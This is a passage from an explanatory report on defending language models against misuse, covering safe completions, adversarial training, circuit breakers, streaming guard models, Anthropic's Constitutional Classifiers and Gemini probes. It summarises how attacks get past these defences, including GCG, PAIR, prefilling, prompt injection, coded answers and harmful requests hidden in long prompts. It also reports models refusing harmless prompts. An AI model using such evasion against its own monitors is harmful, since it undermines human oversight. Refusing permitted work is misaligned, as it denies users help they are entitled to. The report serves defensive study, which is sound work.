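Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in whether they were trained to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which could serve either an honest or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe as the other model on openly malicious requests, but slightly less safe on those involving illicit wrongdoing. It also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a four-point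 scale. Part of that difference comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two models. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

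The remaining failures also seem milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was OpenAI's first product to use safe completions, but it differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

Results from outside OpenAI are less encouraging. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of matched requests in seven areas of harm, including fraud and deception. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. They tested 20 models and sorted the answers to dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave:

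| Kind of answer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer to the request | 52.06% |
| General answer on the same subject | 58.14% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 18.65% |

General answers did no better than direct ones, although they were meant to be a safe compromise. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. Models did much better when they changed the task, for example by answering a question about how a fraud works with an explanation of how to recognise it.

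The models were also inconsistent across different wordings of the same dual-use request. In sets of five wordings, the answers were all safe in 53.24% of sets, all unsafe in 21.39%, and mixed in the remaining 25.37%. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and its harm scores for dual-use answers differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but grading errors alone probably don't explain the wide gap between 58% and 19%.

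Safe completions may still be an improvement on refusals. GPT-5.4, which was trained to give them, came first among the 20 models on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, although it scored only 0.56 out of 1. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the model's refusals but steers its internal activity so that the refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives.

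### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Whether the model refuses or gives a partial answer, an attacker can look for a wording that gets more out of it. Adversarial training tries to find such wordings first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, which applies to classifiers:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

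Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the classifier's parameters. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of those changes. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner part of the formula represents the attack, a search for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer part represents training, a search for parameters that keep the average loss low even under that attack.

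Suppose a spam message has a loss of 0.1 in its original form, and three permitted changes raise the loss to 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0. Ordinary training updates the model to reduce the loss of 0.1, while adversarial training updates it to reduce the 2.0. Adversarial training then searches again, because a different change may now produce the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues ran the inner search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network recognised more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs.

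If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the classifier. However, running PGD does not prove that the worst case has been found. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which searches from many starting points ended at similar losses. The formula also does not cover changes outside S.

The search for adversarial examples is harder in text because words can't be adjusted in tiny steps, as numbers can. Attack programs get around this by altering the numbers that represent each word inside the model, then choosing the real word whose numbers are closest to the result. When the model is a classifier, the trainer still knows the correct label for the altered text, because an insult remains an insult after a misspelling.

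### Training guard models against attack

Guard models are classifiers too, so adversarial training carries over to them more directly than to the models they protect.

An early example is Adversarial Prompt Shield, a guard model described by Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*. It has 66 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and reads the last eight turns of a conversation. Kim and colleagues wanted it to withstand gibberish strings like those from GCG, but generating enough of them for training would have taken too much computation. Instead, they added random words and punctuation to the training examples and kept the original labels. In their tests with language models, the guard cut the attack success rate by up to 60%.

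Kim and colleagues replaced the formula's inner maximum with a random draw. This takes much less computation and teaches the classifier to ignore meaningless additions. But training on random words does not prepare it for an attacker who searches for the worst addition, or for the fluent attacks that came later.

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RigorLLM*, kept the maximum but changed what the defender adjusts. Their system attaches a fixed "safe suffix" to every prompt before checking it. Let s be the prompt, s_adv the attacker's string and s_safe the defender's. They solve

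min over s_safe of max over s_adv of p("Sure" | s + s_adv + s_safe),

where p is the probability that a language model starts to comply. A program improves one string for a number of steps while the other stays fixed, then switches. Afterwards it discards the attacker's string and keeps the defender's.

RigorLLM also paraphrases and summarises each prompt. It then combines a guard model's verdict on all the versions with a verdict based on the most similar labelled examples. The second verdict relies on the assumption that an attack string does not change what a request means, so the altered prompt should still resemble known harmful ones. This assumption holds well for added gibberish, but presumably less well for ciphers and harmless-looking stories. In its developers' tests, RigorLLM detected every harmful prompt that contained an attack string.

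Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) compared adversarial training with other defences for toxicity classifiers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They trained two standard models, BERT and RoBERTa, on Jigsaw, a set of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a set of statements generated by a language model. An attack program then swapped words in texts to try to change how the classifiers labelled them, and succeeded on between 32.6% and 69.1% of texts.

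The researchers tried three defences. The first was adversarial training with a quick, one-step version of the inner search. The second was data augmentation, which mixes ready-made attacked texts into the training data. The third, which required no retraining, switched off the two attention heads (components that control how words in a text influence each other) that contributed most to the errors. The table gives accuracy on attacked texts, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets. The attacked texts had already fooled the original classifier, so accuracy on them without a defence is about zero.

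| Classifier and data | No defence | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.00% (94.88%) | 66.00% (94.71%) | 42.74% (94.96%) | 65.81% (88.74%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.00% (94.45%) | 73.14% (93.89%) | 69.01% (94.89%) | 59.09% (83.56%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.20% (82.33%) | 29.10% (81.36%) | 34.96% (83.16%) | 45.31% (82.87%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.00% (86.24%) | 29.78% (85.52%) | 38.67% (86.90%) | 58.89% (86.48%) |

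Adversarial training helped in every case and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, but it was unstable on Jigsaw. The table shows results from the best round of training. One round later, accuracy on attacked texts fell from 42.74% to 10.93% for BERT and from 69.01% to 12.40% for RoBERTa.

Switching off heads gave the best results of any defence on Jigsaw, but only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic. Much of the apparent gain probably comes from harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. These heads mainly detect toxicity, so switching them off could let more abuse past a filter. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.67 percentage points when 10% of comments were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were.

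The results also varied with the group a text was about. With two heads turned off, BERT recovered 57.5 percentage points of accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments that mention white people and 49.7 points on those that mention black people. On ToxiGen, recovery was highest for texts about Native Americans, at 40.6 points with BERT and 43.2 with RoBERTa, and among the lowest for texts about Chinese or disabled people. Some groups had fewer than 30 examples, so the most extreme figures, such as full recovery for comments about intellectual disability, are unreliable. Even so, a filter's overall accuracy can hide weaker protection for particular groups.

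Furniturewala and Zubiaga extended part of the work to Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Attacks aimed directly at it succeeded 80.5% of the time, while texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa rarely fooled it. Switching off one attention head in one of its earliest layers restored 37.3 points of accuracy on attacked texts, but they did not measure whether this reduced accuracy on ordinary texts. They also did not try adversarial training on Llama Guard 2 or break down its results by group.

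### Training the language model on attacks

For a model that writes text, the min-max formula has no single correct label y, because many different refusals and partial answers would be acceptable. Developers use a sample refusal or a reward model instead. The set S also has no natural limit, because a jailbreak can be any prompt. Developers train on whatever attacks they can collect or generate, so the training covers only part of what a real attacker could try.

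At first, people supplied the attacks. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave in conversation, and developers then train on those conversations with better answers filled in. By 2022, one such collection held about 39,000 attacks. Programs can produce many more. *HarmBench* (2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It also introduced R2D2, an adversarial training method that keeps generating new GCG strings during training and teaches the model to refuse despite them.

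R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack used in its training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against a Mistral model trained with R2D2, compared with 88.7% against one with ordinary refusal training. PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, succeeded 59.9% of the time against the R2D2 model and 69.5% against the other. The R2D2 model also scored lower in a test of conversation, with 6.00 out of 10 compared with 7.60. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other parts of their training, but it shows that the protection can be narrow.

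One remedy is to train the attacker too. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) argues that an attacker and a defender trained separately overfit to each other's flaws. It instead has a single model alternate between the two roles in a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses.

OpenAI has since done something similar on a very large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against a varied group of defenders. The attacker earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, while the defenders had to resist the attack and complete their original task to earn theirs, so they could not succeed by refusing everything. OpenAI then used the attacker when training GPT-5.6 and found no loss of ordinary abilities or rise in needless refusals.

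GPT-Red is built for prompt injection, the planted-instruction attack that Google DeepMind tested on Gemini. In one set of tests, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. After the new training, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did less well on 1,810 attacks that were selected by the security company Gray Swan and hid instructions in outside content. The estimated success rate of those attacks over 15 attempts was 27.0%. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a model by its results against the attacker it was trained against.

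The reward for completing the original task also depends on the user having a known, honest task that the planted instruction conflicts with, as in prompt injection. When the user is the one who intends to deceive, there is no separate honest task to reward.

### Training on altered internal states

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts. It attacks the numbers inside the model, called activations, that represent a prompt while the model processes it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into two parts: f turns a prompt x into activations, and g turns the activations into an answer. Each training example has a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes the harmful answer likely:

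min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it gives the harmless answer even with that change in place:

min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

This brings back the limit ε that jailbreaks had removed, but applies it to the model's internal activations instead of the wording. A single small change to the activations may correspond to many different prompts, which could explain why the protection extends to attacks not used in training. But nobody knows exactly which prompts fall within the limit, so the method offers no guarantee about text.

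Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training to Llama 3's refusal training, along with a related attack on the numbers that represent the model's input text. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded. In a "prefilling" attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | With attacks on internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
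| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Extra refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. When training also included attacks on the model's internal numbers, every attack success rate fell below the original model's. The side effects were small. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the older Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about 1/36 of the processor time. However, Sheshadri and colleagues manually found jailbreaks that worked on their Llama 3 model.

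### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues dropped the attacker altogether. Their "circuit breakers" aim to make a model unable to finish a harmful answer, however the user obtained the first words of it. During training, they compare the activations of the new model with those of an unchanged copy. On harmful text, they minimise

L_s = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)),

where r_old and r_new are the activations of the two models. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the new model's activations away from those that used to produce harmful text, and the answer breaks down. On harmless text, a second loss keeps the activations where they were:

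L_r = ‖r_old − r_new‖.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two losses. Training starts with all the weight on L_s and ends with equal weight on both. The second set includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Zou and colleagues added to discourage over-refusal.

| Test on Mistral models | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
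| Success of PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Success of prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average over all tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversation score (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2 remained slightly better against GCG, the attack it was trained against, but circuit breakers protected against a much wider range of attacks and barely affected conversation. Later work showed that the first tests had overstated this protection. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate with a stronger attack that altered the numbers representing the input. That attack requires access to the model's internals, so it mainly threatens open-weight models.

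Circuit breakers have a more basic limit against deceptive use. Zou and colleagues say that a developer needs to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, and deceptive texts do not form such a set.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its training combines safe completions, instruction in OpenAI's written policy and attacks by other models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. This supports the argument that safe partial answers can reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals, although OpenAI changed too much between the two models to credit any one method.

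OpenAI reports that Astra also resists jailbreaks better, refusing 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the prompts in such tests come from programs refined against earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two precautions against overstating Astra's resistance. In the fixed tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had not been used in Astra's training. In longer conversations, the attackers could adapt to Astra's answers, and a defence counted as successful only if it held in every attempt. Astra improved on earlier models in both kinds of test, which is evidence that adversarial training now protects against some unfamiliar attacks.

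There is less evidence on deception. The fixed jailbreak tests cover biology, violence and hacking, but not fraud. OpenAI says that Astra acts more safely when asked to help commit fraud in settings where it can take actions, such as sending messages or using connected services. The test behind this claim uses difficult examples from real traffic and judges what the model does as well as what it writes. This training can help only when a request looks like fraud, and most requests from the operators in OpenAI's investigations did not.

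### Whose rules, and can they judge intent?

Adversarial training makes a model apply its rules more reliably, so it matters more who writes them, and at present companies do. OpenAI's models now give general answers to some questions about crime that they used to refuse, because OpenAI's staff revised a policy. The company's rules also vary with the user. People under 18 face stricter limits on several subjects, and Astra can be more cautious with accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

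When a company publishes its policy, outsiders can at least inspect it and argue with it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Yuan and colleagues also point out that their human reviewers preferred safe completions while applying their own values, without seeing the policy. That is a limited endorsement, because the reviewers chose between two models from the same company and could not choose a different set of rules.

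Some model behaviour that looks like a moral choice is probably an accident of training. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and a related model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Meta, which makes the Llama models, probably did not intend this. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the study. Publishing the rules would not reveal such gaps, because they appear only when testers break down the results by group.

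People also disagree about whether a rule can judge a user's intent from text. It can when the text makes the intent clear. Uppaal and colleagues had four annotators check the requests used in their study, and the annotators almost always agreed on which were benign, dual-use or malicious. But those requests were written to show their purpose, and a scammer has good reason to hide it.

Supporters of safe completions reply that a model need not guess a request's purpose if it assesses what its answer could do. This works best when the information itself is dangerous, as with the pyrotechnic charge. Even then, a model's answers do not always match its own assessment. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often replied that it should limit its help, although it had not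 done so in its original answer. Better training could correct that kind of failure, but it could do much less about the invitation to a non-existent conference, because nothing in the request or the answer reveals the fraud.

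## How is text moderated while it is being written?

A harmful prompt can pass the input checks, and the model can fail to refuse it despite its training. Companies therefore run separate programs, called guard models and activation probes, that check an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway through. These programs have become much cheaper to run. Anthropic's first system added 23.7% to the cost of running its model, and its latest adds about 1%. But developers built the best-tested systems to stop models from helping with weapons and hacking, so it is less clear how well they work against deception.

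### One exchange, from prompt to answer

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a chatbot's answer to a harmless question, such as how poisonous a pesticide is, can turn into instructions for making a poison several paragraphs later. Checking only the prompt would miss this.

With Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the prompt goes to the language model and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the prompt safe, unsafe or "controversial", where "controversial" means that the right label depends on the context or the operator's policy. The software around the guard then decides whether to end the exchange. If the exchange continues, the language model starts to write, and each token also goes to the guard, which labels the answer so far.

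When a guard flags text, the application can cut the answer off, replace the rest with safe text, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. The Qwen Team connected its guard to a system called CARE, which goes back to an earlier point in the answer and steers the model in another direction.

### Delay or exposure

The operator also has to decide when the user sees the text. The user has to wait if the application holds back the whole answer until a check is complete, but if it shows each word immediately, the user may read harmful text before the check stops it, as *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) notes. The application can then delete the text from the screen, but the user may already have copied it.

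In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a system that holds each sentence in a buffer while a guard model checks it and the language model writes the next one. The display therefore runs about one sentence behind the model, and the user sees only text that has passed the check.

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 short sentences or parts of sentences. Each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for all 16 checks, they would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, they added only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At that speed, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so the guard finishes checking one piece before the next is complete. At 320 tokens per second, the guard fell slightly behind and the delay grew to 102.5 milliseconds.

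These figures measure the delay at the end of the answer, but the user also has to wait for the first sentence. At 40 tokens per second, a model takes a quarter of a second to write ten tokens, and the check can't begin until then.

### Whole answers, sentences and tokens

A guard that checks every token can react soonest, but it bases its decision on the least text. An answer that begins by naming the first step in making a chemical may turn into a textbook summary, a refusal or a detailed recipe. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that guards flag sensitive but harmless text and are weaker against jailbreaks because they lack the rest of the answer.

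Training such a guard is also difficult because most training data has only one label for the whole answer. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this label doesn't show where the harmful content begins. The Qwen Team estimated that point automatically. For each possible cut-off point in a harmful answer, several language models continued the text from there. If at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text before the cut-off was unsafe on its own. The first token to meet both conditions was marked as the start of the harm.

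In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that one odd score doesn't stop it. The Qwen Team compared it with a version that reads the finished answer. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The token-by-token version averaged only about two points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate test, people marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 answers, and the guard raised its first flag in that sentence about 86% of the time. The task was harder when the text included the model's written reasoning, which is long and informal. In those cases, the guard detected harm within 128 tokens 66.8% of the time.

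SentGuard checks the text at the end of each sentence. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. One of the five sets comes from the same collection as SentGuard's training data, so the table averages only the other four.

| Guard | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at some point |
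|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, designed for whole answers | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, designed for tokens | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| SentGuard, designed for sentences | 90.7% | 8.1% |

Most of SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from one test set, WildGuardTest, where it caught 88.73% within two sentences, compared with 52.82% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On XSTest, the gap was less than three percentage points.

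SentGuard's training on unfinished answers probably matters at least as much as its use of sentences. When Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete answers, it caught 61.27% of the harmful WildGuardTest answers within two sentences. This suggests that a guard for complete text won't work well on unfinished text without retraining.

### Forecasting harm from a partial answer

The guards above look for harm in the text so far. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, y₁…yₜ, the target is

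V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[O(x, y₁…yₜ + continuation)],

where O is a safety judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed answer, and E is the average over plausible continuations. To approximate this average, four language models each wrote four continuations, and a guard model scored all 16. If 12 of them scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number directly, so it doesn't have to generate any continuations when it is in service.

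Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 answers that people had marked. They counted an intervention as on time if it came before the end of the first harmful sentence.

| Result for harmful answers | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard's F1 score was 97.5, compared with 95.9 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Every answer in the test set is harmful, so false alarms are impossible and both scores are inflated. On harmless answers chosen because they sound risky, the two guards had almost the same false-positive rate, 4.5% and 4.6%.

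A forecast can still stop an answer that would have stayed harmless. One variant of StreamGuard was trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, and it missed only 3.8% of harmful answers, but its false-positive rate rose to 6.8%.

The guard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on the version. A language model with 8 billion parameters took longer than that to write one token in the same tests, so an application could check each token before showing it without falling far behind.

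### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

A guard needs the prompt to classify the answer, because "Yes, mix them in equal parts" could refer to paint or to explosives. But a guard given the prompt can learn to ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. A guard they trained in the usual way classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

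This is because the harm began with the first token in 97.8% of the harmful answers in the training data, so the guard could get most labels right from the prompt alone. A guard that judges by the prompt alone could also block a refusal, or the kind of safe partial answer that OpenAI now trains its models to give.

Lenin and colleagues then trained the guard on 106,043 further answers designed around its mistakes. About half of the harmful answers began with safe text. The team averaged the parameters of the old and new versions to produce HaloGuard 2.0. The average F1 score on six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%.

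HaloGuard 2.0 gives each token a probability of harm, p, and stops the answer if either of these conditions holds:

- pₜ ≥ 0.975 for one token
- pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70 for two tokens in a row

The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches a gradual drift. A single score of 0.80 between two low scores does not trigger a stop. When the guard checked 64 answers at once on one processor, it took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer.

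### Guards that read the operator's policy

Most guards are trained to detect a fixed list of harms, but a bank, a school and a novelist's writing tool would each need a different list. Some newer guards accept a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language. Lenin and colleagues give gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Shieldstral as examples, and Kavumba and colleagues add DynaGuard.

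This flexibility could help prevent deceptive use. For example, a bank could forbid its chatbot to write messages in the name of another bank, without waiting for a developer to train a new guard. However, all four guards classify complete text, so the operator has to either withhold the answer until it has been checked or let users see it before then.

Qwen3Guard-Stream moderates text while it is being written and gives the operator a limited choice between two modes. Strict mode treats "controversial" text as unsafe, while loose mode treats it as safe.

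### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models with a narrower task. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that sets out what content is allowed and forbidden. For instance, it allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic then uses language models to generate training examples from the constitution. Changing the policy therefore requires new training data and retraining.

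The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer as the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had a refusal rate of 0.38% on ordinary traffic and needed 23% more computation, which Anthropic gives more precisely as 23.7%.

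**Judging the exchange as a whole.** Further testing showed that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that read only the answer. Both techniques also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

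A single "exchange classifier" replaced the two separate classifiers. It first checks the prompt, then repeatedly checks the growing answer together with the prompt. This makes a coded word easier to recognise, because the classifier also sees the request that defined it. The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the two it replaced, because it used a larger model to check the answers.

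To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade in which a smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't lead to a refusal, so the first classifier can be fairly crude.

Suppose it costs 1 unit to run the second stage on an exchange. The first stage costs about a third of that, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is then

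1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total. Making the second stage cheaper would therefore save little more, and the best target for further savings is the check that runs on all traffic. Compared with the earlier exchange classifier, the cascade cut costs by a factor of 5.4, partly because it also used newer models and more efficient software.

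**The linear probe.** Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with an activation probe. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe needs only a little arithmetic. For each token t, it calculates a score

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ is a list of activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are numbers set by training. A standard function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. In an example based on the open model Gemma 3, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate guard model would need about 8 billion.

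One token can have a high score by chance, so during training the probe uses the average score of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2. The high score alone would give a probability of harm of more than 99.9%, but the average, −1.375, gives about 20%. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number.

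Each training exchange has only one label, which again does not show where the harm starts. If two answers share a harmless opening but one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty, while training heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a safe answer.

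On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe almost matched the larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

**The combined system.** In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores:

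final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe uses almost no compute, so the formula for the cascade's compute gives roughly 0 + 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The saving over the exchange classifier is about 40-fold.

Anthropic tested each design by paying people to attack it and try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much harmful detail as an unprotected model would give.

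| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

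No attack on the final system answered all eight questions in that much detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But the counts are small. At the rate in the top row, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The protected models also differed between tests, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of them.

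Paid volunteers also aren't the strongest attackers. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in comparable detail. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. They report no such jailbreaks for the final system, but the cascade's score in the table would not have revealed its vulnerability to them.

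The final design explains only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. A rebuilt version of the first generation with a new decision threshold, shown in the top row of the table, refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in "shadow" mode, a trial alongside the live service.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that read only the prompt, and its findings informed the ones Google uses.

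Their main difficulty was long prompts. A user can give Gemini up to about a million tokens, such as an entire codebase with one harmful request in it. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so the harmful part barely changes the average, just as a short string of gibberish can escape a perplexity filter. Training on such long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead changed the probe to calculate a weighted average of its scores for every stretch of ten tokens and use the highest one.

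| Type of prompt and error | Simple averaging probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The new probe almost solved the problem of length but still missed many disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

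They set the decision threshold to limit false alarms for ordinary users. In their measure of error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. As a result, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.71% of short, harmless security questions, so people who defend computer systems for a living would experience most of the false alarms.

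Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, uses the probe alone to classify a prompt when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain prompts in between to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash did when it was run on every prompt. The margins of error overlap, so the reduction in use of Flash is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

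### The Iris Cyber Probe

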